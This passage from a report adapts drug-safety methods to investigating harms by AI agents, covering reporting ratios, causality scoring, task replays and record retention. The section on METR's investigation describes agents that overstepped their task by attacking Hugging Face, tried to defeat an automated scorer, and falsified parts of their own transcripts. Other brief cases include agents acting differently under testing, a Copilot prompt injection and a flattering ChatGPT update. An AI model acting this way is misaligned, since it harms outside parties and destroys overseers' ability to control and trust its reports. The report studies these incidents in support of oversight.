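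This weakness comes from the method's main advantage. Agent A's exposure affects a and b equally, so it cancels out of the ROR. A general tendency of Agent A's customers to complain a lot also cancels out, as does a tendency of all customers to report data alteration more than other harms. But anything that makes all of Agent A's harms more common cancels out too. A tendency to report data alteration by Agent A in particular does not cancel out, and it has the same effect on the ROR as a real excess.

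Studies have compared these ratios with relative risks from epidemiological research. The European guideline says that the two are correlated, but Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlation as moderate to weak and limited to certain predictable, objectively measurable reactions. They advise against using the ratios to compare the safety of two drugs. By the same reasoning, ranking AI agents by PRR would not show which are safer.

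### How one notorious agent hides another

Suppose a different agent becomes notorious for altering data and attracts 300 reports of it. Agent A hasn't changed and still has 12 such reports out of 400, or 3%, but other agents now have 340 out of 7,900, or 4.3%. Agent A's PRR falls from 5.7 to 0.7 and its expected count rises from 2.6 to 17, so it now appears to alter data less often than expected.

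Drug safety specialists call this *masking*. To meet the Evans thresholds, Agent A would now need 37 reports of data alteration instead of six. The usual remedy is to remove the notorious product's reports and recalculate the PRR, which returns to 5.7. A computer could do this for every harm, leaving out the largest contributor each time. Analysts who look only at the full database would see a ratio below 1 and might conclude that Agent A is safe, which Cutroneo and her co-authors warn against.

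Many reports about one fault in an agent can also make another fault harder to detect. If Agent A has a long outage and 600 customers complain about it, the share of reports about the agent that describe data alteration falls to 12 in 1,000, and the PRR falls to 2.3.

### Publicity, type of use and duplicates

General publicity about Agent A has little effect on the PRR if it increases all of the agent's reports by the same factor, but publicity about one fault can inflate the PRR for that fault. If a television item about Agent A altering data prompted 24 additional reports of that fault, the PRR would rise from 5.7 to 16. In medicine, the effect can spread to related products. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin left the market because of severe muscle damage, reports of the same damage with other statins increased. Analysts can check for this effect by calculating the ratio month by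 month to see whether it was already high before the news. Cutroneo and colleagues report that recent studies have found that publicity distorts signal detection less than researchers used to think.

The type of use is harder to deal with. People with diabetes have a higher risk of pancreatitis, so diabetes drugs get reports of it even if they don't cause it. Agent A may likewise have many reports of altered data because customers use it mainly to edit databases, while most of its competitors answer customer emails. Suppose other database agents have 1,200 reports, 36 of which describe altered data. That is 3%, the same as for Agent A, so comparing Agent A with only those agents gives a PRR of 1.0.

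*Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, a pilot study with four drugs in the European database, restricted the comparison in this way to drugs from the same area of medicine. This removes some false alarms, but it can also remove real signals. If an anticancer drug damages the heart, comparing it only with other anticancer drugs may hide the damage, because many of them damage the heart too. Likewise, a PRR of 1.0 among database agents could mean that Agent A doesn't have a fault or that all database agents share it. Cutroneo and her co-authors recommend running the analysis on the full database first and using the restricted version as a check.

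Duplicate reports can produce a signal from only a few distinct cases. If seven of Agent A's 12 reports were copies of the other five, removing them would leave a chi-squared value of 2.5, and the agent would no longer meet the thresholds. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, removed 3,363,487 of 21,645,384 records from the American database (15.5%) by keeping only the latest record for each case number. This method removes old versions of a case, but not duplicate reports on the same patient under different case numbers.

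### How many signals hold up

Under European rules, a flagged pair is a "signal of disproportionate reporting". Regulators rarely act on the ratio alone. Someone still has to check whether the reaction is new and read the individual reports.

Disproportionality methods have detected many adverse reactions earlier than other methods in use, according to the European guideline. Cutroneo and colleagues also cite a review of signals that the FDA found in its own database. The review concluded that the methods work well for drugs in their first five years on the market, for old drugs whose use has changed, and for minor problems that doctors overlook. The share of flagged pairs that turn out to be real reactions seems to fall the longer a medicine has been on sale, possibly because the obvious reactions are discovered early.

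Published studies have a worse record. Academics can download the American reports for free and have produced a growing number of disproportionality analyses, but regulators overlook most of them and later research doesn't corroborate them. A published PRR above 2 is weak evidence that a medicine causes harm, though the uncorroborated findings may still be right, since often nobody has tried to confirm them. A review of 100 randomly chosen studies found that many overstated the causal link, neglected biases or gave doctors advice that the data could not support, especially in their abstracts.

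In response, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a reporting guideline called READUS-PV. It has 14 items for the article and four more for the abstract, according to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*. It covers how researchers should describe an analysis, not how they should carry it out. A study could follow every item and still use a badly chosen comparison group, although readers would be more likely to notice. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, a critique of the guideline, objects that nobody has shown it reduces false positives, and suggests testing it on published analyses.

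AI companies and journalists would face the same temptation to overstate findings. With a public database of agent reports, anyone could quickly calculate hundreds of ratios and publish the most alarming one.

### Harms that appear late

None of the four formulas includes time, so a report of liver failure counts the same whether the failure occurred after two days or two years. In principle, the method can therefore find delayed harms, and Cutroneo and her co-authors include late-onset reactions among its main targets. But a harm is reported only if somebody suspects the product. The method works best for rare, distinctive events that doctors readily blame on drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. For common conditions such as cancer and heart disease, Cutroneo's review recommends searching healthcare records instead. The heart attacks caused by rofecoxib are in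 this second group.

When a harm is already common in reports, its PRR cannot rise very high, so a signal is harder to detect. Suppose accounting errors make up 30% of the reports on all other agents. Even if every report on a new bookkeeping agent were about accounting errors, the PRR would be only 3.3. For the PRR to reach 2, accounting errors would have to make up 60% of the new agent's reports.

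Delay makes detection harder in at least three other ways:

- **Fewer reports.** Suppose Agent A's 12 reports arrived within a year. If data alteration came to light so late that customers reported only a tenth as many cases for every agent, the PRR would stay about the same, but Agent A would get roughly one report a year. It would need two and a half years to collect three.
- **Wrong product.** If customers have switched agents by the time they find the damage, they may blame the new one. If half of Agent A's 12 reports went to other agents, its PRR would fall from 5.7 to 2.5.
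- **Products of different ages.** Older agents in the comparison have had time to collect reports of slow harms and a new agent has not, so the newcomer's PRR for those harms is too low.

*Time-to-onset analysis* recovers some of the lost information by comparing how long different harms take to appear after people start using a medicine. Harms caused by the medicine may cluster at a certain time after the first dose, for example in the second week or after a year, while the timing of unrelated events should have no particular relation to that dose.

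Suppose 80% of Agent A's other reports concern events in the first 180 days of use, but only two of the 12 data alterations (17%) happened that early. A standard test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two such cumulative percentages. Here the gap is at least 63 percentage points. With 12 reports in one group and 388 in the other, a gap of more than about 40 points would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. An analyst would have reason to ask what changes in the agent after six months. Perhaps its stored notes from earlier jobs have grown long enough to cause confusion. The 300 reports on the notorious agent would not affect this result, because the test uses only Agent A's reports.

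Analysts can also fit a *Weibull distribution*, whose shape parameter describes how the risk changes over time. A value below 1 means the risk falls with continued use, a value of 1 means it stays constant, and a value above 1 means it rises. The value would be below 1 for an agent that fails mostly because users set it up badly, and above 1 for an agent that accumulates errors in its memory.

Time-to-onset analysis is only a partial remedy because it can't use harms that nobody reported. It also needs the dates of first use and of the event, which are often missing. Recent products add another problem because their harms will all look early. If an agent came out 180 days ago, every reported harm must have appeared within 180 days of first use. Analysts have to compare the agent with other products at the same age or correct for the missing late cases.

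For agents, analysts should measure the time from the start of use to when the agent makes a mistake, not to when someone discovers it. Otherwise, a yearly audit could make an agent that errs from its first day look as if it fails only after eleven months.

Reports can come long after an event, even a sudden one. For the 75 self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues took from the AI Incident Database, the average reporting delay was 170 days. They propose a correction from epidemiology called *nowcasting*, which scales up recent counts using past reporting delays. If 40% of such harms usually come to light within six months, 12 reports after six months suggest a total of about 30. The correction requires knowing the usual delay, which is unknown for a new kind of harm.

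### Testing after every report

A related method looks for groups of people instead of products. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that everyone in the database has used the same system, such as one bank's loan algorithm or one vaccine, and tests whether any group of users files more than its share of the reports. If men aged 18 to 29 received 5% of the doses, for example, the analyst might test whether they account for more than 10% of the reports of a side effect. The factor of 2 between those percentages, which the paper calls β, leaves a margin for groups that report more readily than others.

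The analyst can repeat the test after every new report. With an ordinary test, someone who checks often enough will eventually find a "significant" result by chance. Dai and her co-authors avoid this problem with a test that works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the next report will come from the group. If the limit on the group's share is 10%, a moderate bet might multiply the money by 1.45 if it wins and by 0.95 if it loses. If the group's true share is at or below the limit, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to ten dollars is at most 10%. With 29 groups, the analyst waits until the money reaches 290 dollars before raising an alarm, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the groups below 10%.

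The betting test was run on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States in 2021. With β set to 2, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. With β set to 3, it flagged the two groups on 5 April and 15 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected.

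These results are impressive, but the team chose myocarditis because they already knew it had been linked to the vaccine, which a regulator in February 2021 would not have known. They also had to estimate how many doses each group received by combining separate figures for age and sex. Young men get myocarditis more often than other people even without a vaccine, so their large share of the reports did not by itself show that the vaccine was responsible.

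The second experiment used American mortgage applications from 2019 at three large lenders. Nobody had filed reports, so Dai and her co-authors simulated them. They tested 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age, for unusually high rejection rates among financially healthy applicants. In one version, rejected applicants were more likely to complain if their finances were healthy. The betting test then needed 638 reports on average with β at 1.2, and the groups it flagged first had a true relative risk of 1.70. With β at 1.8, it needed more than 16,000 reports.

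The results depended heavily on how people reported. In another version, applicants with *poor* finances complained most. A quicker but less strict variant of the test, with β at 1.6, raised the alarm after 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, so they were hardly worse off than anyone else. The paper gives a rule for converting overrepresentation into risk. If a group files 1.75 times its share of the reports and overreports by at most 25%, its true relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. But the reports don't show how much a group overreports. In the simulations, the most extreme groups overreported by 40% to 170%.

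For agents, the groups could be types of customer. Suppose companies that let a bookkeeping agent work without human approval make up 20% of its customers but file half of the reports. The test could flag this within a few dozen reports, whereas the PRR would need other agents for comparison. However, the test requires knowing that those companies are 20% of the customers, and usually only the developer knows that. The test shortens only the time from the first reports to the alarm, so if the first report arrives eleven months after the first error, the test starts eleven months late. Vaccine safety programmes also run repeated tests on the health records of vaccinated people, which are kept whether or not anyone suspects the vaccine.

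### What analysts would have to settle for agents

Nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI incident reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says AI incident analysis is still in its infancy and that finding patterns across many incidents requires a common taxonomy and reporting system. Mengesha and colleagues say there is no agreed way to analyse AI incident data and no validated method for monitoring AI systems after release.

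Catalogues such as the AI Incident Database are also the wrong kind of data for this analysis. Dai and colleagues excluded them from their method because they collect striking events from many systems instead of many users' experiences of one system. The database held 1,200 incidents as of October 2025. Spread over 100 products and 50 kinds of harm, that would be about one incident for every four product-harm pairs, so hardly any pair would reach three incidents. Drug safety researchers have used disproportionality analysis on databases with as few as 500 reports, so a handful of popular products might have enough incidents, but the ratios would mostly reflect what journalists find interesting.

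In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose collecting the missing reports from people affected by a specific AI system. They know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use. They describe an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse dangerous ideas, such as stopping medication. So many people posted examples online that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Social media worked as a reporting system because the fault was immediate, widespread and funny, unlike a wrong entry in a company's accounts.

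Even with enough reports, analysts would have to decide whether to calculate the ratio for each release of an agent or for all releases together. If Agent A's 12 reports of data alteration are spread evenly over six monthly releases, each release has only two, below the minimum of three. Analysts could calculate the ratio both ways, but this would produce more false alarms. The European guideline also recommends watching for sudden increases in a product's reports, which in medicine can indicate a bad batch. For an agent, they could indicate a bad update, provided that analysts count reports by the date the agent acted.

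The vocabulary needs a similar compromise between narrow and broad categories. One customer may report "data altered", another "wrong record" and a third "unauthorised edit". If each is a separate category, Agent A's 12 reports become three groups of four, and four is too few to pass the Evans thresholds unless the comparison reports are split in the same way. But a single category called "error" would include nearly everything. European regulators search at the second most detailed level of MedDRA, which has performed well in tests. They treat two terms as synonyms if someone reporting a single case could not reasonably be expected to know which to choose. That is a good rule for agents too. An auditor can see that an entry is wrong, but not whether the cause was a bad instruction, a memory fault or a misread invoice, so the categories should describe what she sees.

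The comparison set may be the hardest to settle. The method assumes that the other products are varied and that most of them don't cause the harm in question. This is reasonable for thousands of unrelated medicines, but many agents run on the same few models. Suppose Agent A's underlying model causes the data alteration, and other agents that use this model account for 4,000 of the 7,600 comparison reports. If they alter data as often as Agent A does, its PRR drops from 5.7 to 1.6, below the usual threshold. Analysts could group agents by model as well as by brand if developers disclose which model each agent uses. If all the models shared the fault, every agent would have a PRR of about 1, and only a comparison with people who do the same work without an agent could reveal the fault.

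Finally, someone would have to test the thresholds. Drug regulators test theirs against lists of known drug reactions, checking how many a threshold detects, how quickly it detects them and how many false alarms it raises. No such list exists for agents. To build one, investigators would have to establish, case by case, which reported harms an agent had caused.

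## Judging whether the product caused the harm

*Causality assessment* judges whether a medicine caused the harm in a single case, unlike a signal search, which compares many reports at once. For the 58-year-old man with jaundice, an assessor first checks the timing, since jaundice that began before the first dose would rule the medicine out. She then asks whether the medicine could plausibly cause jaundice, for example because a related medicine also injures the liver. She also looks for other causes, such as viral hepatitis, gallstones or another drug.

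Doctors can also test the link by stopping the medicine to see whether the patient recovers (*dechallenge*), or by giving it again to see whether the harm returns (*rechallenge*). A positive rechallenge is strong evidence that the medicine caused the harm, but doctors rarely attempt rechallenge after a serious reaction because a second bout of liver damage, for example, could kill the patient.

### Categories and scores

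The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase, sorts cases into the six categories of the WHO-UMC system. The last column of the table applies these categories to the invented bookkeeping agent.

| Category | What the assessor finds in a patient | Bookkeeping equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, a specific and recognisable event, no other explanation, recovery on stopping, and return on rechallenge if one was necessary | Wrong entries start with the agent, stop without it and return in a rerun |
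| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, recovery on stopping | The same, without a rerun |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but an illness or another drug could explain it | An employee also entered purchases that year |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing and a plausible alternative | The errors began before the agent arrived |
| Conditional | More data needed or on the way | The provider is still retrieving the logs |
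| Unassessable | Too little information, or contradictory information, and no way to add to it | The provider has deleted the logs |

The *Naranjo scale* replaces overall judgement with ten scored questions. The man with jaundice gets 2 points because the jaundice began after he took the medicine, 1 because it cleared when he stopped, 2 because tests ruled out other causes, and 1 because blood tests confirmed the liver damage. His total of 6 makes the medicine a "probable" cause (5 to 8 points) rather than a "definite" one (at least 9). If nobody had tested him for hepatitis, he would lose the 2 points for ruling out other causes, and the medicine would be rated only a "possible" cause.

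Delayed harms score low on this scale. A cancer that appears ten years after treatment gets 2 points for timing and 1 for the biopsy, but loses 1 if something else could have caused it. It won't disappear when the patient stops the medicine, and nobody can test the link by giving the medicine again. Even if the assessor excludes every other cause and finds earlier reports of the same reaction, the total is 6. Regulators therefore assess such harms mainly by comparing groups of users and non-users.

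In the study that Naranjo and his colleagues published with the scale in 1981, two physicians and four pharmacists assessed 63 suspected reactions. Pairs of assessors agreed on 38% to 63% of cases when they used only the usual category definitions, and on 83% to 92% when they used the scale. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.21–0.40 to 0.69–0.86. That is a large improvement, although the same people assessed the same cases both times. Agreement also doesn't show that the assessments were correct, because six people who apply the same flawed rule can agree on a wrong answer.

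A newer approach has a similar limit. Algarvio and colleagues describe a Portuguese centre that uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which each finding makes a drug more or less likely to be the cause. The network cut processing time from days to hours, and its results agreed closely with expert judgement. But experts had defined the network, so the study is better evidence that the network is fast than that it is accurate.

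### Switching the agent off and running it again

Some of these steps are easier with an agent. The accounts show the date of each entry, and the agent's permissions show whether the agent could have made that entry. Other causes might include an employee who used the same login, the program that read the scanned invoices, or a badly written company accounting rule.

Dechallenge means switching the agent off. If the wrong entries stop, that is evidence that the agent caused them, but a company that has just discovered a year of errors will probably also start checking its books more carefully, which could explain the improvement too. A fairer test would assign each invoice at random to the agent or to a human bookkeeper for a month and compare the error rates.

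In the hypothetical web shop example, dechallenge can't show whether the coding agent caused the harm, because the faulty code keeps exposing customers' orders after the agent is removed. Similarly, a cancer caused by a medicine persists after the patient stops taking it.

For an agent, rechallenge means replaying the task from a saved copy of its starting state, including the model release, the instructions, the memory and the files. A language model's output is usually partly random, so an agent may make an error in one run and avoid it in the next. Investigators therefore have to replay the task many times, then change one component and do the same again.

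Suppose the bookkeeping agent's provider saved everything. Investigators replay one February job 50 times with the agent's memory and 50 times without it. The memory contains the note "Laptops go under office costs". The agent misfiles the purchase in 14 of the replays with memory and in 1 of those without.

The error rate is 28% with memory and 2% without, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 12 to 40 percentage points. If memory had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 2,600 experiments. So the memory contributed to the error under these conditions. If the replays reflect what happened in February, about 13 of every 14 errors the agent made with its memory would not have happened without it.

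The agent booked the purchase correctly in 36 of the 50 replays with memory, so the memory alone doesn't guarantee the error. The single error without memory shows that something else can cause it too. The replays don't show which note was harmful or who wrote it. If an employee dictated the note, the agent was following instructions. The replays also don't show how often a human bookkeeper would make the same mistake, or whether the agent makes it at companies where its memory holds different notes.

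Removing the memory also shortens the agent's input, which could itself affect the agent's behaviour. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a study of diagnosing misbehaviour in language models, found controlled changes to the prompt or environment by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis. But it warns that investigators may not know what a change altered, and recommends combining several methods. In this case, investigators could run another 50 replays with equally long but irrelevant notes, and 50 more with only the laptop note deleted.

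Changing one component at a time can miss causes that produce harm only in combination. After a 2025 update led ChatGPT to flatter its users, OpenAI suggested that several changes to training had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together.

Investigators need many more replays to detect rare errors. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an error that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

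Still, no doctor could do anything like this with a patient, because taking a medicine changes the body and a second dose never starts from the same state as the first. Investigators can restart an agent from the same state a hundred times, using a dummy bank account so that no money moves. If each replay costs 50 cents in computing, the experiment costs $50. Replaying an agent that works for several days would cost far more.

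### When a replay fails

The outside world may have changed since the original job. For example, a supplier may have updated its price list, or the tax authority may have revised its guidance. Investigators can give the agent the recorded web pages instead, but they won't have recordings of any pages it didn't open the first time.

The developer may also have retired the model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that reconstructing an incident can require the same model version and running conditions. If a newer release handles the invoice correctly, investigators still learn little about the release that got it wrong.

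An agent may behave differently if it detects a test. A bank account with no history might reveal the replay, and an agent that then followed the accounting rules more carefully would appear not to have caused the harm. Investigators can search the agent's reasoning text for mentions of testing, but Ezell and his co-authors caution that this text doesn't always accurately describe the process that led to the action.

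A replay is impossible if the provider has deleted the trace. As of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

Short retention periods prevent most investigations of slow harms. Suppose half of an agent's harms are discovered within 180 days, half of the rest within the next 180, and so on. The table shows how often the trace would still exist at discovery.

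| Retention period | Harms with a surviving trace |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 11% |
| 90 days | 29% |
| 1 year | 75% |
| 2 years | 94% |

Investigators could still replay some of the bookkeeping agent's errors despite the eleven-month delay, because the agent repeated the error until 29 December. The auditor discovered it on 14 January, when a 30-day log would still go back to 15 December and cover the last two weeks of errors. However, investigators would be testing the December memory and release, and might never learn how the error started in February. The coding agent made its mistake once, on 10 March, and the shop noticed 237 days later, too late for a 30-day or 90-day log to help.

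Ezell and his co-authors recommend storing complete logs for a standard period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They also suggest keeping logs longer from the outset for riskier work, such as helping people with financial decisions. This second approach is more useful for harms that nobody has noticed yet. By the same logic, logs of work on code that controls access to customer data should be kept longer too.

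Logs cost money to store and contain private information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* says that removing names may not fully protect the people in the logs. A provider could keep full traces for high-risk jobs only, but it would have to predict which jobs those are.

### What an investigator needs to know

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for analyzing an agent incident as the end of a chain of causes. They draw on the study of human error in fields such as aviation, and sort the causes into three groups.

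| Factors | What they cover | Possible example in the bookkeeping case |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and *scaffolding*, the software that connects the model to its tools | The scaffolding cuts off the second page of long invoices |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available | The company's instructions don't mention equipment |
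| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent applies a note about one laptop to all equipment |

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident. The term "cognitive" describes what the agent visibly did, without assuming that it thinks like a person. Sorting causes this way can be useful because different people control different factors. The developer can repair the scaffolding, and the company can rewrite its instructions to the agent.

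To find out which factors were at work, investigators need three kinds of data:

- **Activity logs:** everything that went into and came out of the model and the surrounding software, including its reasoning text, with times and identifiers.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version and settings, records of what changed between versions, and, for severe incidents, secure access to the model itself.
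- **Tool information:** which tools the agent used, what it tried to do with them, what errors they returned, and their state before, during and after the job.

Ezell and his co-authors would put the less sensitive items in the incident report, such as the version and redacted logs. Developers and the companies using the agents would keep the rest for investigators who ask.

They illustrate the need with the crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. From public information, they could not tell whether the system had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had recognized the difference and followed the commands anyway. These explanations call for different repairs. The full logs and reasoning text might have shown which was correct, and therefore whether Microsoft's repair addressed the cause.

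The framework is a proposal, and the paper doesn't test whether two investigators using it would reach the same conclusion. The framework also has no equivalent of the Naranjo points, so investigators can use it to generate hypotheses about causes but not to grade how well the evidence supports them.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents led to an investigation with far more access than outsiders normally get. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning text, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis.

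The investigators' findings depended on how much material they had. On the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set for the third visit, and the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly drawn messages to agents in that set. They discovered only with this larger set that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

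The agents were taking a cybersecurity test whose creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation shared ideas on a message board they had created, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR looked at the reasoning text of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In that text, 97 expressed interest in the automated scorer, such as how it worked or how to reach it. Of the 100, 89 were also looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 intended to help other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60. An AI system assigned these labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully.

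The agents already had a way to produce the correct answers. But they had inferred from a research paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by a forbidden route. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked another company, largely to learn how to defeat a check that OpenAI had not switched on. Many transcripts show that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

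This explanation fits the timing and the reasoning text, but METR could not rerun the test with only solvable tasks, or without the message board, to see whether an attack still followed. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so the investigators could not query it. In WHO-UMC terms, the impossible tasks look more like a "probable" contributing cause than a "certain" one.

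Other doubts remain:

- About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. Those that METR found were small experiments, but better falsifications might have escaped notice.
- The investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some decisions in the editing.

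The investigation also did not examine how training had produced this behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called in July for investigations into how such motives arise from training and deployment. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. But METR had no mandate to pursue this.

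Some evidence had disappeared even though the investigation began within weeks. On 6 July, after a security problem, OpenAI replaced the server on which agents had been leaving messages, which erased the earlier messages. An investigator who arrived eleven months later, as the bookkeeping company's auditor did, would probably have found much less.

### When many agents and people contribute

Removing one component at a time works best when a harm has one main cause. In the Hugging Face attack, agents posted discoveries that others copied and extended, while a few coordinators assigned work. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. This resembles a dechallenge, but it doesn't show how much the coordinators had contributed because so many other agents stopped at the same time.

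A hypothetical payment fraud shows the difficulty on a smaller scale. One agent copies a false bank account from an email into a supplier's record. A second agent prepares a payment without comparing the account with earlier ones. An employee then approves the payment in a batch of 200 without reviewing it. If any of the three had acted differently, the company would have kept its money, so each appears responsible for 100% of the loss, and the shares add up to 300%.

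If another agent had independently copied the same false account from the same email, removing either copying agent alone would change nothing. A test that removes one agent at a time would therefore clear them both.

Investigators could test every combination instead. Four contributors, each either present or absent, give 16 combinations, or 800 runs at 50 replays each. Ten contributors give 1,024 combinations and 51,200 runs, and testing every combination of 700 agents is far beyond any budget. The employee can't be reset, because she now knows that the payment was fraudulent. To judge her part in the incident, investigators have to rely on records of who could approve payments and what checks the company required. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* includes these details in the context that companies should preserve. It also warns that the memory systems of current agents may not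 record enough to trace an incident through several agents.

Preventing the next fraud doesn't require dividing up the blame. Ezell and colleagues use their categories to look for corrections that different parties can make, and several of these can work together. In the payment case, phoning the supplier whenever its bank details change would stop the fraud, whichever agent copied the false account.

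## Active surveillance: searching records as use continues

Causality assessment starts with a case that somebody has noticed. In *active surveillance*, investigators search on a planned schedule through the records of everyone who used a product, whether or not anyone has complained. Vaccine regulators learned the value of such records in 1999, when they could not resolve a safety concern using only the handful of reports that had raised it.

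### The RotaShield vaccine

On 31 August 1998 the FDA approved RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By 7 July 1999 doctors and others had reported 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Officials suspended vaccination, and the manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew the vaccine on 15 October. By then there were 101 confirmed cases, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*.

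The people who read the reports knew to look for intussusception. A few infants had developed it in the trials, but too few to be statistically significant, and the trials weren't designed to assess that risk. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* recounts that the package insert still listed it as a possible adverse event, and that VAERS, the national reporting system, had a search term ready for it.

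Fifteen reports were not clearly more than would be expected by chance. Without the vaccine, between 18 and 56 infants in 100,000 get intussusception in their first year, according to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*. American infants had received roughly 1.5 million doses by June 1999. Counting one week after each dose gives about 29,000 infant-years, in which 5 to 16 cases would be expected even without the vaccine. Doctors don't report every case, so the true number was probably higher than 15, but nobody could tell from the reports how much higher.

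A national case-control study compared how many infants with and without intussusception had recently received the vaccine. The risk was higher from 3 to 14 days after vaccination. According to the summary in *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*, it peaked at more than 30 times the normal level 3 to 7 days after the first dose, and overall the vaccine caused about one extra case per 10,000 recipients.

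The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran trials with more than 60,000 infants and found no link with intussusception, according to *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants*. *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024* reports that studies after approval did find a link, with about one to two extra cases per 100,000 infants. If half of 60,000 trial infants received the vaccine, that risk would cause less than one extra case in the whole trial, so detecting it requires records on several hundred thousand infants.

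### Searching records without pooling them

Researchers had to organise the RotaShield case-control study after the alarm, whereas a standing system has the records ready before a question comes up. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run one such system, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, with large healthcare organisations such as Kaiser Permanente since 1990. Each organisation holds its own patients' vaccination records, diagnoses and hospital stays. Together they cover more than 10 million people at a time, or 3% to 4% of the US population.

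The FDA's Sentinel system is larger and deals mainly with medicines. In 2007 Congress told the agency to gain access to records on 100 million people by 2012. The agency met that target with a pilot project, and Sentinel began full operation in 2016. Most of the records belong to health insurers and cover the prescriptions and treatments the insurers have paid for.

Suppose the FDA wants to know whether a new diabetes medicine causes a certain liver injury. All the insurers keep a copy of their records in the same layout, so analysts can write one program that works everywhere. The program picks out people who have just started the medicine, follows each of them for 90 days, and counts the injuries. Each insurer runs it on its own computers, checks the output, and sends back only the totals. No patient's record has to leave the insurer. Three insurers might return these invented figures:

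| Insurer | New users | Cases expected at the background rate | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 4.0 | 9 |
| B | 12,000 | 1.6 | 4 |
| C | 18,000 | 2.4 | 5 |
| Total | 60,000 | 8.0 | 18 |

Unlike a count of spontaneous reports, this table has a denominator, and it includes injuries that no doctor blamed on the medicine. But insurers record diagnoses as billing codes, which can be wrong, so investigators often have to check a sample of cases against the medical notes. Many Americans also change insurers every few years. If a patient takes the medicine while insured with company A and develops cancer eight years later while insured with company C, neither company's records show both the medicine and the cancer.

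### Repeated testing as data arrive

Since 2005, the Datalink's analysts have tested the totals for some new vaccines every week, because waiting five years to run a single test might expose millions more people to a harmful medicine.

Ordinary tests give too many false alarms when analysts repeat them as data accumulate. If an analyst runs a test with a 5% false-positive rate ten times while data accumulate at an even pace, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With 50 tests, it is about 32%. The betting test that Dai and her co-authors applied to vaccine reports is one solution. The Datalink's analysts have mostly used another, the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*.

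That test compares two explanations of the number of cases. Under the first, the product is harmless and the expected number is E, which is 8 in the insurers' table. Under the second, the true rate is whatever fits the data best, so the expected number equals the observed number O, which is 18. The Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing exactly 18 cases under each explanation. Dividing the second probability by the first and taking the natural logarithm leaves:

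*log-likelihood ratio = E − O + O × ln(O / E)*

*= 8 − 18 + 18 × ln(18 / 8) = 4.6*

A value of 4.6 means that 18 cases are about 99 times as probable if the medicine raises the rate to 2.25 times the background as they are if it has no effect. When O is no higher than E, analysts set the ratio to 0, because they are only looking for increases. "Maximised" means that the test uses the best-fitting rate. In the older version, the analyst had to name an increase in advance, such as a doubling.

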